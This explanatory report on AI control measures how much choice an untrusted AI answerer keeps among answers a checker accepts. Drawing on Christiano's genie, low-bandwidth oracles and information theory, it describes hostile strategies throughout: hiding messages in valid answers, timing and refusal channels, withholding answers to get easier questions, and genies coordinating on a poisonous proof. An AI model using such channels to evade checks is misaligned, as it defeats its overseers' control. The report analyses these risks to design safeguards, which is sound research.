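# Measuring an untrusted AI's discretion by counting the valid answers it can choose among

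## An untrusted answerer, a checker and the choice left between them

The discretion of an untrusted AI system is its freedom to choose among answers that all pass the same check. Suppose a company owns a system that designs circuits far better than the company's engineers do, but has reason to distrust the system's aims. The company can still get some use out of the system if a simple program tests each design before anyone builds it. The test rejects any circuit that computes the wrong thing. But many different circuits may pass, and the system picks which of them the company receives. If one of them happens to serve some end of the system's own, the test does not stop the system from picking it. Counting the answers that pass gives a rough measure of this freedom, and the base-2 logarithm of the count expresses it in bits.

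An untrusted AI system, the answerer, supplies an answer, and a trusted procedure, the checker, accepts or rejects it. The checker is usually a short program. This arrangement only makes sense for questions whose answers are easier to check than to find, since otherwise the users could do without the answerer.

### Answers that are easy to check

Such questions are common. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP*, an introduction to an open problem in computer science, gives the example of a housing list. Four hundred students have applied for one hundred places in a dormitory, and the Dean has supplied a list of pairs who may not both get a place. If a colleague proposes a hundred names, checking them means looking up 4,950 pairs, which a computer does in an instant. Finding a suitable hundred from scratch may be hopeless, because there are more ways to choose them than there are atoms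 in the known universe, too many to ever try them all.

Computer scientists put problems of this kind in a class called NP. Roughly, a yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether an acceptable list exists, and the certificate is the list itself. Nobody has proved that finding certificates is harder than checking them, and Scientific American notes that some problems that looked hopeless turned out to have shortcuts. For this report, it is enough that the answerer can find certificates that its users cannot.

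A certificate removes the need to trust whoever found it, but only for the property being checked. Suppose the colleague has a dozen friends among the applicants, all compatible with one another. He can search for an acceptable list that includes all twelve, and if he finds one, it will pass the Dean's check. The theory of proof systems has the same gap. Soundness requires that a dishonest prover almost never gets a false statement accepted, but it does not restrict which of several valid certificates the prover hands over.

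Which answers count as valid also depends on who checks them. In *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagined a genie that answers only by pointing to ordinary evidence, such as the location of the remains of Malaysia Flight 370, that is clear to any competent person without further trust in the genie. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz objected in the comments that people are poor checkers. If asked how to solve climate change, a genie that has to satisfy people would choose from the plans that sound good to them, which are not the same as the plans that would work. Likewise, when the checker is a program, the valid answers are all the answers it would accept, whether or not its programmer would be pleased with them. A bug that lets wrong answers through therefore adds to the valid answers.

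### Counting the choice in bits

One bit of information halves the number of possibilities. Someone who narrows eight suspects down to four has gained one bit and needs two more to identify a single suspect, for a total of log2 8 = 3 bits. If the number of possibilities is not a power of two, the logarithm is not a whole number. In 1928, Ralph Hartley proposed measuring information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities.

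If a question has N valid answers and the answerer's only choice is which one to give, its discretion is log2 N bits. More generally, discretion is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options open to the answerer.

For example, suppose an answerer must colour four points in a row, giving each point one of three colours, so that neighbours always differ. The first point can have any of the three colours, and each later point can have either of the two colours not used on the point before it. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 valid answers, or about 4.6 bits of discretion. Without the rule there would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 colourings, or about 6.3 bits, so the check removes less than two bits of discretion.

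Those remaining bits can carry a message. For a row of 100 points, N is 3 × 2^99, which is 100.6 bits. Each point after the first has two permitted colours, so an answerer could use the alphabetically earlier one for 0 and the later one for 1. The resulting 99 digits are enough to spell a twelve-letter word in ordinary eight-bit text, with three digits left over. The checker would still accept the answer, because neighbouring points differ in colour.

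At the other extreme, some questions have exactly one valid answer. Then N = 1 and log2 N = 0, so an answerer that must reply has no choice. If it may stay silent, it has two options, so one bit of discretion, which comes entirely from being allowed not to answer. On the four-point row, allowing silence makes little difference, since it raises the number of options from 24 to 25, or from 4.58 bits to 4.64.

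The number of valid answers doesn't measure harm. All 24 colourings of the short row are presumably harmless, while a question with only two valid answers might have one that is disastrous. The count limits the risk only when combined with an estimate of how rare the harmful answers are.

### Christiano's genie

In the LessWrong forum post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano (2010) analysed a deliberately extreme version of the problem. His answerer is a genie that is cleverer than all human scientists and engineers combined, hates humanity and wants to destroy civilisation. It lives in a bottle, and everything it says passes through a filter that its owner controls. The owner also has some leverage, because the genie cares most about its own release, and he can either destroy it or release it into another world, from which it can no longer affect this one.

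The obvious filter passes any message that solves the stated problem and blocks everything else. The owner might ask for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and free the genie once a valid proof arrives. Christiano himself objected that a valid proof can still contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the genie more influence. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI. In the terms used above, the filter leaves the genie log2 N bits, and N is enormous for long proofs because a proof can take detours, include unnecessary lemmas and use any variable names.

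One commenter on Christiano's post complained that the scheme had only moved the difficulty into the filter. This is less of a problem for mathematical proofs, because a fairly short program can mechanically check a fully formal proof, even if finding it took genius. Another commenter estimated that very good code has about one error per 10,000 lines, so a short checker has a decent chance of having none. But even a flawless checker would not have helped with the encoded threat.

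The owner learns from Christiano's second filter only whether the genie succeeded, which is at most one bit. The genie cannot produce a "yes" without giving the filter a real solution, so a genie that has found none has no options. Christiano also fixed the timing, so that the filter accepts messages for, say, ten minutes and always reports at exactly the ten-minute mark. Without some such rule, a genie that could choose the second at which the "yes" appeared would have 600 options instead of one, or more than nine bits.

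Once the owner knows that a proof exists, he can use a standard trick to get the proof itself. He asks one genie for a proof of length 1, frees or destroys that genie according to the result, then conjures a new one and asks for a proof of length 2. He continues until some genie succeeds. Then he asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0, and if that fails, one beginning with 1, and so on digit by digit. He ends up with the shortest proof the genies could find, and among proofs of that length, the first in alphabetical order. No genie chose which proof he got, and Christiano claimed that in a strong sense, though one difficult to formalise, the genie had "exactly zero influence" over the result.

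The procedure is slow, needing about two questions per digit. In a faster version, the owner removes the genie's discretion directly by adding random constraints to the problem, each of which about half of all possible proofs satisfy. If N proofs were valid at first, roughly N/2^k remain after k constraints, so each constraint removes about one bit of discretion. Once only one valid proof is left, the filter can safely let the whole message through, because the genie has no choice about what to say. Christiano estimated that a proof a trillion digits long would take about 80 questions. This is consistent with two binary searches of about forty steps each, one for the length and one for the number of constraints.

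The extra precautions are needed even though the filter guarantees that the proof is correct. A commenter called jimrandomh explained why most clearly in the discussion below the post. The danger is not false information but correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you". A genie that just hands over an answer will choose whichever valid one is "correct, honest, and maximally poisonous to you".

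The scheme's weak point was its incentives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, objected that the genies might coordinate without communicating, since each could predict that the others were in the same situation and reasoning in the same way. If they all settle on one poisonous proof, every genie asked about a shorter length or an opening digit that doesn't match it stays silent. Each silence is a false "no" that the filter cannot detect, and the search ends at the poisonous proof. If the genies are willing to do this, they can steer the search to any valid proof they can find, and the procedure leaves them as much choice as the first filter did.

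Christiano replied that a genie which stays silent is destroyed and gains nothing from what later genies achieve, so none of them would stay silent. He conceded that he could not prove a statement of the form "a rational agent will do X". About two years later Wei Dai, another participant, asked whether he still believed the argument in light of *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. That post describes two agents with opposed goals who would both have gained from making a deal before either knew a certain digit of pi, although the deal is bad for one of them once the digit is known. Genies might likewise commit to cooperate before any of them knows whether it will have to make the sacrifice. Christiano answered that he had learned much since writing his own post and that the scheme does not work. His objection to the first filter still stands, since it did not depend on the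 scheme.

### A short list of permitted answers

A blunter way to limit the choice is to write out the permitted answers in advance. This is an old suggestion for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposed restricting the output to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which is 1.6 bits per question. The same paper warned that the protection weakens, because each further question or richer answer format gives the oracle another chance to pass on part of a hidden message. The first three significant figures of a probability, for example, can take 900 values, or nearly ten bits. Even an oracle limited in this way can still steer human development through the content of its answers.

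Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned the suggestion into a formal design called the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume that the answerer is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its greatest possible reward from escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would lead to its release. Unrestricted, it will give that answer. The operators therefore give it a list L of allowable answers and make sure that none of them leads to an escape. Its discretion is then the logarithm of the number of answers on the list, which the operators choose. If they cannot vet answers one by one, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages.

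The design does not depend on the oracle's attitude to humanity, but it does assume that the oracle is episodic, meaning that its only goal is the reward for its next answer, not the state of the world many questions later. Otherwise, it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Using several oracles raises the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that operators trust messages of up to 5 bits (32 possible answers) but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. The operators could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest. This is safe if they can verify and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can only judge the two halves together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

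A list of harmless answers can also be longer than "low bandwidth" suggests. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, gives the example of choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The operators fund the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, and reward the oracle if its choice does better over the year. Choosing one of a million options conveys about 20 bits. Reading a project's name won't persuade anyone to open the box, but the choice of project could matter a great deal. A commenter described how this might go wrong. Suppose one of the projects would stop a hostile AI that is about to arise, and that AI, once in power, would give the oracle its maximum reward. The oracle will then recommend a different project.

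A checker also defines a list of permitted answers, but nobody has written it down. For four points in a row, the list has only 24 entries. For the Dean's dormitory, it may be too long for any computer to print, and counting its entries can be harder than finding one. The operators of a low-bandwidth oracle know the length of their list and can read every entry before they ask the question, whereas the owner of a checker usually knows neither how many answers it would accept nor what most of them would do.

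## How the number of valid answers limits the risk

If owners knew roughly how many answers their checker accepts and how likely any one of them is to do harm, they could multiply the two numbers to get an upper limit on the risk from an answerer that picks the worst answer it can find. The limit holds however clever the answerer is, because the proof assumes nothing about how it chooses. The limit has two forms, which rest on different assumptions, and the simpler form gives badly wrong results when applied to the wrong count.

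### Answers listed in advance

Suppose the operators of an oracle have written a list of 1,000 permitted answers. They have read each one and judge that it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm. They can't rule out harm entirely because they might not know, for example, that an answer names a supplier whose parts have a hidden defect. But the answerer may know exactly which answers are harmful, if any are.

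This knowledge makes the risk at most a thousand times greater. Let w be the state of the world, including every relevant fact that the operators don't know. For each answer y on the list, let R(y) be the set of states in which using y would do harm. The operators' judgement is that, for every y, w lies in R(y) with probability at most β. The answerer sees w and picks an answer in any way it likes. It can only do harm if w lies in R(y) for at least one y on the list, and the probability of that is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

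P(harm) ≤ P(w in R(y1)) + P(w in R(y2)) + … + P(w in R(yN)) ≤ Nβ

If there are N valid answers and each has at most a probability β of being harmful, the probability that any of them is harmful is at most Nβ, by the union bound. With N = 1,000 and β = 10^-6, this limit is 10^-3. Each further bit of discretion doubles it. At twenty bits there are 1,048,576 valid answers and Nβ is greater than 1, so the bound no longer restricts the probability of harm.

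Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proved this result in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They were studying overfitting, a statistical problem in which an analysis picks up a pattern that exists only in the sample. It often happens when analysts use the same data to decide what to test and then to test it. In one of their simulations, an analyst had 10,000 variables, none of them related to what she wanted to predict, so no rule could be right more than half the time on new data. She selected 500 variables that looked promising in both her training data and a separate holdout set, built a rule from them, and checked the rule on the same holdout set. It appeared to be right more than 63% of the time.

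Their Theorem 9 limits this kind of damage. In the theorem, a first analysis looks at a random dataset and outputs one of a finite number of values, and a second analysis uses that value on the same dataset. If each value, when chosen without looking at the data, would make the second analysis go wrong with probability at most β, then a value chosen after looking does so with probability at most β times the number of possible values. The result about oracles follows by replacing "dataset" with "state of the world", "first analysis" with "answerer" and "going wrong" with "harm". The statistician's first analysis usually isn't hostile, but the theorem covers any first analysis, including one that does as much damage as possible.

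The product Nβ also limits the average number of harmful answers on the list. If that average is 0.001, then at least 999 times out of 1,000 the list contains no harmful answer, so even an answerer that knows everything cannot pick one. The true risk may be far below Nβ. If the only danger is a single unlikely fact that would make all 1,000 answers harmful, the risk is one in a million, whatever the answerer does. The risk reaches Nβ only if no two answers are ever harmful in the same state of the world.

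The operators can use a different β for each answer, since the proof only adds up the probabilities. Suppose 999 answers each have one chance in a billion of doing harm and the last has one chance in 1,000. The total is about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the last answer, and removing that answer reduces the total to about one in a million. The operators have to set these probabilities before the answerer replies, because a possibly hostile answerer's choice of an answer is itself evidence that the answer is harmful.

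N overstates the answerer's influence if its choice only partly determines what the operators do. For example, the operators might toss a fair coin and, on tails, ignore the answerer and pick from the list at random. A theorem in *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (2019) covers such cases. It replaces N with a sum over the list, where each answer's term is the highest probability, over all states of the world, that the operators use that answer. With 1,000 answers, each term in the coin example is 1/2 + 1/2,000, so the sum is 500.5. Ignoring the answerer half the time therefore removes only about one of its ten bits.

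### Why the list has to come first

Suppose a laboratory keeps a dangerous virus in a vault with a random six-digit code. Any code named in advance has a one in a million chance of opening the vault, so β is 10^-6. The operators ask the answerer for the code, and the checker tries each proposed code on a copy of the lock, so exactly one answer is valid. With N = 1, the formula gives a risk of one in a million, but the only valid answer always opens the vault.

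The mistake is in the list with one entry. That entry depends on the code the laboratory set, so the operators could not have written the list without knowing the code. Theorem 9 requires the list to be the same in every state of the world. Here that list contains all million codes, so Nβ is 1.

Mathematical questions can go wrong in the same way, even though their valid answers don't depend on chance. Many security systems rely on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Only one pair of factors is correct, and if the number protects a bank's payments, a thief could use that pair to break the protection. Nearly all other pairs of numbers are useless to a thief, but users need to know whether the one pair that passes the check is dangerous.

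The first form therefore suits lists that the operators write themselves. For valid answers that only a checker defines, there is a second form, which compares two ways of choosing among them. Let h(y) be the probability that a valid answer y would do harm. An answer picked uniformly at random from the N valid ones does harm with probability

(h(y1) + h(y2) + … + h(yN)) / N

No valid answer has a negative probability of doing harm, so the largest of these probabilities cannot exceed their sum, which is N times their average. The worst valid answer is therefore at most N times as likely to do harm as a random valid answer. The factor of N assumes that the random choice is equally likely to pick each valid answer, and a choice that favours some answers over others would give a different factor.

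In the vault example, the worst valid answer and the random one are the same, and both are certain to do harm. The bound is still correct, because it limits only the risk that the answerer's choice adds. Here the choice adds none, and the danger comes from the question. Christiano gave a similar caveat about his scheme in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* Even if the genie has no influence over the answer, its owner may be in trouble if, say, almost all cures for cancer also wipe out humanity.

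An answerer can reach the full factor of N. If exactly one of 1,000 valid answers is harmful, a random choice does harm one time in 1,000, but an answerer that knows which one is harmful can choose it every time, so the low share of harmful answers gives no protection. The risk is small only if the valid answers probably include no harmful one, which means the average number of harmful answers among them must be well below one.

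Users who are unsure how many valid answers there are should use the largest number they consider possible, because the average can be far too low. Suppose a question normally has one valid answer, which is harmless, but one time in 1,000 a bug in the checker lets a million answers through, one of them harmful. The average number of valid answers is then about 1,001. A randomly chosen valid answer does harm one time in a billion, because the bug has to occur and the choice then has to fall on the one harmful answer. A hostile answerer does harm whenever the bug occurs, or one time in 1,000, which is a million times the risk from a random choice.

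How much one bit matters depends on the risk from a random valid answer. Commenters argued about this under *How to safely use an optimizer*, a forum post about getting useful answers from an untrustworthy AI system. One of them, Gwern, imagined asking such a system for a plan to cure cancer. The plan needs a database, and two products would work equally well, but one ships with default passwords that users tend to leave unchanged. Outsiders break in through these passwords and copy the AI system. Gwern argued that a system with control over this one choice could make the leak nearly certain.

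Another commenter replied that this takes far more than one bit. An answerer with one bit of discretion chooses between two complete plans, so it can't freely set a plan's most important detail. Suppose half of all valid plans use the insecure database and the answerer must choose between two valid plans picked at random. At least one of the two uses the insecure database with probability 3/4, so a hostile answerer raises the chance of a leak from 50% to 75%. That is less than Gwern feared but still a large increase, whereas doubling a risk of one in a million hardly matters. Gwern is right about the more general point that even slight steering is dangerous when ordinary valid answers are already risky.

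### Silence and timing

Both forms must count every option the AI has, not only the valid answers. Allowing it to refuse adds one option, as it did for the row of four points, so its discretion becomes log2(N + 1) bits.

Refusing to answer can also do harm. If engineers ask why a dam is cracking and get no answer, they may lose the dam. The first form must therefore include refusal as an option with its own probability of harm. The second form needs a different baseline, because a random valid answer is never a refusal. If refusal is the only harmful option, the baseline risk is zero, so N times that risk is also zero even though the AI can do harm by refusing. One remedy is to draw the baseline uniformly from all N + 1 options, including refusal.

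If the answerer can also choose among T delivery times, it has T × N ways of answering and one way of refusing, for a total of log2(TN + 1) bits. The row of four points has 24 valid colourings, so if the answer may arrive at any second within an hour, there are 24 × 3,600 + 1 = 86,401 options, or 16.4 bits. The colouring accounts for less than five of those bits. If the users record the arrival time to the microsecond, the total rises to 36.3 bits. Zhang, Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the time of an observable action can in principle carry unlimited information.

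The simplest remedy is a fixed delivery time, like the ten-minute mark in Christiano's filter, which makes T = 1. If that time is one hour, users wait the full hour even if the answerer needed only a second, and they get nothing if it needed 61 minutes.

A related problem in computer security is that the timing of a program's outputs can reveal secrets. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, use a second program to delay the outputs. This can keep the information in the timing below any chosen limit, though a stricter limit makes the system slower. As *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) explains, the second program predicts when an output will be ready and holds back any output that arrives early. If the output is late, the second program switches to a longer prediction, and only these switches reveal anything.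 For example, if it delivers an answer only after 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on, up to 1,024, there are eleven possible delivery times, which can reveal about 3.5 bits. An answer that could arrive at any whole minute up to 1,024 could reveal ten bits.

### A series of questions

Over a series of questions, the numbers of options multiply, so the bits add. One commenter on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* suggested asking only questions with unique answers, so that the genies couldn't choose among answers. But they could still refuse to answer, which leaves one bit per question. One hundred such questions allow 2^100 patterns of answers and refusals, or 100 bits.

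By choosing which questions to answer, the AI can send a message and also determine which of the hundred problems the users get to solve. With β = 10^-6, the limit is useless after 20 questions. To keep the risk below one in 1,000 over all hundred questions, β would have to be below about 10^-33, and it's hard to imagine how anyone could justify such an estimate. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* raised the same worry about an oracle that gets one bit per question by choosing when to reply, and asked, "Can you conquer the world in one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less? Maybe." A kilobyte would take about 8,000 questions.

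Users normally base later questions on earlier answers. Dwork and colleagues allow for this by treating all the earlier answers as one long answer. The number of possible long answers is at most the product of the largest number of valid answers possible at each step. Suppose the first question has two valid answers, and the second has either one or 1,000, depending on the first reply. There are then 1 + 1,000 = 1,001 possible sequences, below the limit of 2 × 1,000 = 2,000. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) notes that limiting the measure from the coin-toss example at each step also limits it for the whole series.

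But β now has to apply to whole sequences of answers. For every possible sequence, the users need to know how likely they are to do harm by acting on all of it. Answers that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as when two oracles each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend verifying the first half before asking for the second, which also reduces the number of valid answers. The checker accepts only the correct first half, so the oracle's only choice on that half is whether to give it.

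The bound treats several instances of the answerer as one. It covers every combination of their answers, so it holds whether or not they can coordinate. Suppose the users ask ten instances to colour the row of four points and read all ten replies. There are 24^10 possible combinations, or 45.8 bits. If a program passes on only the alphabetically first of the ten colourings and deletes the rest, the users can receive only 24 different results, and the ten instances together have 4.6 bits. This is consistent with a lemma by Dwork and colleagues that further processing of an output cannot increase the information it carries.

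A cap on refusals also saves many bits. Dwork and colleagues use the idea in an algorithm called SparseValidate, which lets analysts run many yes-or-no tests on a holdout set but stops after a certain number of tests have failed. The operators of an oracle could similarly stop for good at the third refusal. Over 100 questions with unique answers, the possible records are those with no refusals, one, two or three:

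1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751

That is 17.3 bits instead of 100. With β = 10^-6, the probability of harm is at most about 17%. If the operators stop at the first refusal, there are only 101 possible records, and the limit falls to about one in 10,000.

Honest failures also count toward the cap, so the operators have to choose questions they expect the answerer to solve. This rules out a search like Christiano's. His fast version needs about 80 questions, many of which have no solution, because the owner is looking for where solutions run out. The owner can't stop at the third "no", so genies willing to withhold answers control up to 80 bits in total.

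### Holding out for an easier question

Refusing is especially useful to a hostile answerer if the users react by asking for less. The method in *How to safely use an optimizer* has this problem. It is for users who would be happy with any valid answer but suspect that a few are dangerous. They pick a random hash function, a rule that scatters all possible answers over m boxes, and accept only valid answers that land in the first box. The rule only has to make any two answers land independently of each other, which takes far fewer random digits than a fully random rule would.

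Each valid answer has one chance in m of landing in the first box. If D of the valid answers are dangerous, then by the union bound, the probability that at least one of them lands there is at most D/m. For example, suppose there are N = 10^12 valid answers, of which D = 1,000 are dangerous, and the users set m to 10^9. About 1,000 valid answers land in the first box, so the answerer still has about ten bits of discretion, but the chance that any of those answers is dangerous is at most one in a million. The chance that no valid answer lands there is at most m/N, or one in 1,000.

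The users don't know that there are 10^12 valid answers. They might start with m = 10^14, at which probably none survive, and divide m by ten every time the oracle fails to answer. An honest and capable oracle would reply once m had fallen to around 10^12 or 10^11, but a hostile one can pretend to find nothing and wait for m to fall further, as the post warns. By the time m reaches 10^6, a million valid answers survive, and the chance that a dangerous one is among them may be as high as one in 1,000. At m = 1,000, the survivors include one dangerous answer on average.

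The users can prevent this by setting a minimum for m in advance. If they stop at 10^9, the oracle has six chances to give a dangerous answer, one for each value of m from 10^14 down. Adding up D/m over the six rounds gives a total risk of at most about 1.1 in a million, nearly all of it from the last round. The oracle can still refuse in every round and leave the users with no answer.

A commenter proposed starting with a very large m and lowering it slowly, so that the first proof the oracle produced would leave it only a couple of bits of choice. When the post's author replied that the oracle might be withholding answers, the commenter said that the users should then give up on it, but they would first have to notice the withholding. The author suggested comparing several different oracles, since an oracle that didn't answer a question that another one answered would reveal that it was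 withholding. This fails if all sufficiently capable oracles withhold answers to the same questions. The author thought that this would take almost perfect coordination, since each oracle would have to predict which questions people could answer with the help of the others. As with Christiano's genies, it's hard to be sure that they couldn't manage it.

Even a firm lower limit on m only works if the users set it far above the number of dangerous answers, or one of them may survive, and below the number of valid answers, or probably no answer will survive. The author expected the range between these two numbers to span many orders of magnitude and suggested estimating the number of valid answers from easier problems with known solutions, but admitted it was unclear how to do this in practice.

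## Entropy, baselines and other ways to count in bits

The number log2 N depends on how many valid answers there are, but not on how likely the answerer is to give each one. Most measures of information do depend on those probabilities. Some that seem natural for measuring an AI system's influence can be zero for the answerer that users have most reason to fear.

Suppose a museum has to move a painting and asks for a route. The checker accepts any route that gets the van there before closing time, and four qualify: A, B, C and D. An honest answerer would propose A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. Because there are four valid answers, the discretion is two bits.

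### Entropy

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced entropy as a measure of uncertainty. If an answer has probability p, seeing it conveys log2(1/p) bits, so rarer answers convey more. Here route A conveys one bit, B two bits, and C and D three bits each. Entropy is the average:

H = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits

Goshen College's *Entropy of the English language* does the same calculation for a four-letter alphabet with these frequencies, and finds that the eight-letter message AAAATTCG has 14 bits. The message can be written in 14 binary digits if A is coded as 0, T as 10, C as 110 and G as 111, since the letters then take 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 digits. Using two digits for every letter would take 16.

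Entropy never exceeds log2 N. The proof uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If P gives the answers probabilities p1, p2, … and Q gives them q1, q2, …, then

D(P‖Q) = p1 log2(p1/q1) + p2 log2(p2/q2) + …

This sum is zero when P and Q are the same, and it is never negative. Reversing its sign turns each term into p log2(q/p). Since ln x is at most x − 1, each such term is at most (q − p)/ln 2. The q's add up to at most 1 and the p's to exactly 1, so the reversed sum cannot be positive.

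If Q is uniform, every q is 1/N, and the formula becomes D = log2 N − H. So entropy equals log2 N minus the divergence from a uniform choice. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) gives this relation for a family of entropies. The honest answerer's divergence from a uniform choice is 0.25 bits, so its entropy is 1.75 bits rather than 2.

### Why a hostile answerer can have no entropy

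Now suppose thieves are waiting on route D and the answerer wants them to succeed, so it proposes D every time. The entropy of its answers is 1 × log2 1 = 0, because there is no uncertainty about which route it will propose, even though it had four routes to choose from and chose the worst.

Min-entropy has the same problem. It is log2(1/p), where p is the probability of the most likely answer, so it is one bit for the honest answerer and zero for the one that always proposes D. Min-entropy is useful when someone wants to keep a secret, since an attacker with a single guess does best to name the most likely value. Smith argued for a measure of this kind in *On the foundations of quantitative information flow* because measures based on Shannon's entropy can't limit the threat from a leak. But a museum is no safer when its answerer is easy to predict.

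Entropy can also be tiny when the answerer does respond to circumstances. Suppose 1,024 routes qualify. Route A is always safe, and each of the others has a one-in-a-million chance of an ambush, with never more than one ambush at a time. A hostile answerer knows where any ambush is, and it proposes the ambushed route if there is one and A otherwise. It therefore proposes A about 99.9% of the time, and the entropy of its answers is only 0.02 bits. Yet the risk of being ambushed is about one in 1,000, compared with at most one in a million for any route fixed in advance. The ten bits given by log2 N allow for this roughly thousandfold increase.

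### Divergence from an honest answerer

Divergence works better than entropy here because it compares the answerer with an honest one. An answerer that always proposes D has a divergence of log2(1 ÷ 1/8) = 3 bits from the honest answerer, and it makes theft eight times as likely. The probability of theft rises from 1/8 to 1 if the thieves succeed whenever the van takes route D, and from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 1,000 if they are there only one day in 1,000.

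The factor of eight is also the most that any harm can increase. Let h be the probability that a given answer does harm, and let r be the largest value of p/q over all the answers. Then

p1h1 + p2h2 + … ≤ r × (q1h1 + q2h2 + …)

because each p is at most r times the matching q. The logarithm of r is another member of the family that van Erven and Harremoës study, the divergence of order infinity. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes it as the worst-case counterpart of ordinary divergence. The two are equal for an answerer that always proposes D, but in general they differ:

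| How the answerer chooses | Entropy | Min-entropy | Divergence from honest | Largest possible increase in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 1.75 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | none |
| Uniformly at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.25 bits | twofold |
| Always D | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits | eightfold |

Ordinary divergence is an average, so it can hide rare steering. Suppose an honest answerer gives a particular dangerous answer once in a million times, and a hostile one gives it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves honestly. The divergence is only 0.12 bits, but the dangerous answer is 10,000 times more likely. Limiting harm therefore requires the largest ratio, across all answers, of the hostile answerer's probability to the honest one's.

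An answerer with two bits of discretion can depart from honest behaviour by three bits, because log2 N uses a uniform choice as its baseline. A random route is D one time in four, so always proposing D raises the risk by a factor of four, or two bits. The honest answerer proposes D less often than that, so always proposing D is a larger departure from honest behaviour. The danger to the museum is the same whichever baseline is used.

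The worst-case figure is at least log2 N for any baseline restricted to the valid answers. The N probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/N or less, and an answerer that always picks that answer multiplies its probability by at least N. Using an honest system with strong habits as the baseline can make the figure much larger. If the honest system never gives one of the valid answers and a hostile system does, the divergence is infinite.

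An honest baseline is still useful for detecting steering. Suppose the museum thinks there is a 1% chance that its answerer always proposes D, and a 99% chance that it is honest. Each D multiplies the odds of hostility by eight, so after three in a row, the probability of hostility is about 84%. But this calculation requires knowing how often an honest answerer would propose D, and the museum may lose the painting after the first D, before it has enough evidence.

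### Optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed another way of counting in bits, two years before he objected to Christiano's genies. His method ranks all possible outcomes by how much a system prefers them, and counts those ranked at least as high as the one it achieved. The system's optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of the total number of outcomes divided by this count. If a system gets its second-favourite of eight outcomes, two of the eight rank at least as high, so its optimization power is log2(8/2) = 2 bits.

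If the outcomes aren't equally likely, the measure uses the probability of doing at least this well without any optimization, instead of a count. An answerer that gets its favorite route, D, scores two bits against a route picked at random, which would be D one time in four, and three bits against an honest answerer, which would pick D one time in eight.

Optimization power measures what a system achieved, while discretion measures what it could choose. A system that finds a vault's six-digit code has hit one possibility in a million, which is about 20 bits of optimization power, but its discretion is zero because only one answer is valid. In the example of the row of four points, if the answerer's favourite of all 81 colourings is valid and it gives that one, it has about 6.3 bits of optimization power. Less than two of those bits come from obeying the users' rule, and the other 4.6 are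 its discretion.

Measuring optimization power also requires ranking the outcomes by the system's own preferences, which an untrusted system may hide. Yudkowsky suggested inferring what a system wants from some of the evidence and then testing the inference on further predictions. Counting valid answers doesn't need this step, because log2 N is the same whatever the answerer wants.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that the number of bits depends heavily on the size of the space of possible outcomes. For example, suppose a program is meant to print the smallest number it can, and prints 0. This counts as 33 bits of optimization if the printer has room for ten digits and 66 bits if it has room for twenty, although the task is no harder. The same objection applies to log2 N. If a checker accepts any variable names in a program, allowing longer names adds bits without giving the program's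 author any new way to affect what the program does.

The bits also don't measure effort. One commenter compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same, which leaves only two solutions and counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a pleasant song when played as a sound file. Far more strings qualify, so the second task counts as fewer bits, even though writing a song is hard and a few lines of code can solve the first task. Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy because people see the short program immediately. It would be the harder of the two for someone who could only try random strings.

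A ranking also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) tried to fix this with utilities, numbers that express how strongly a system prefers each outcome. Its variant calculates the expected utility above that of the worst outcome, then the share of it that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 4 and 8 and have default probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The best outcome contributes 2 of the 3 units of expected utility, so achieving it counts as log2(3/2), or about 0.6 bits. Adding an impossible fourth outcome worth −1,000 raises the count to almost two bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects the variant because of this sensitivity to invented outcomes, although it describes the number as falling, and here it rises.

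Another variant, from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, translates utilities into probabilities, so that maximising expected utility becomes the same as minimising the average number of bits used to encode the outcome. But utilities have no natural unit, and doubling them all doubles the number of bits, so that number has no fixed meaning.

### Bits at a distance

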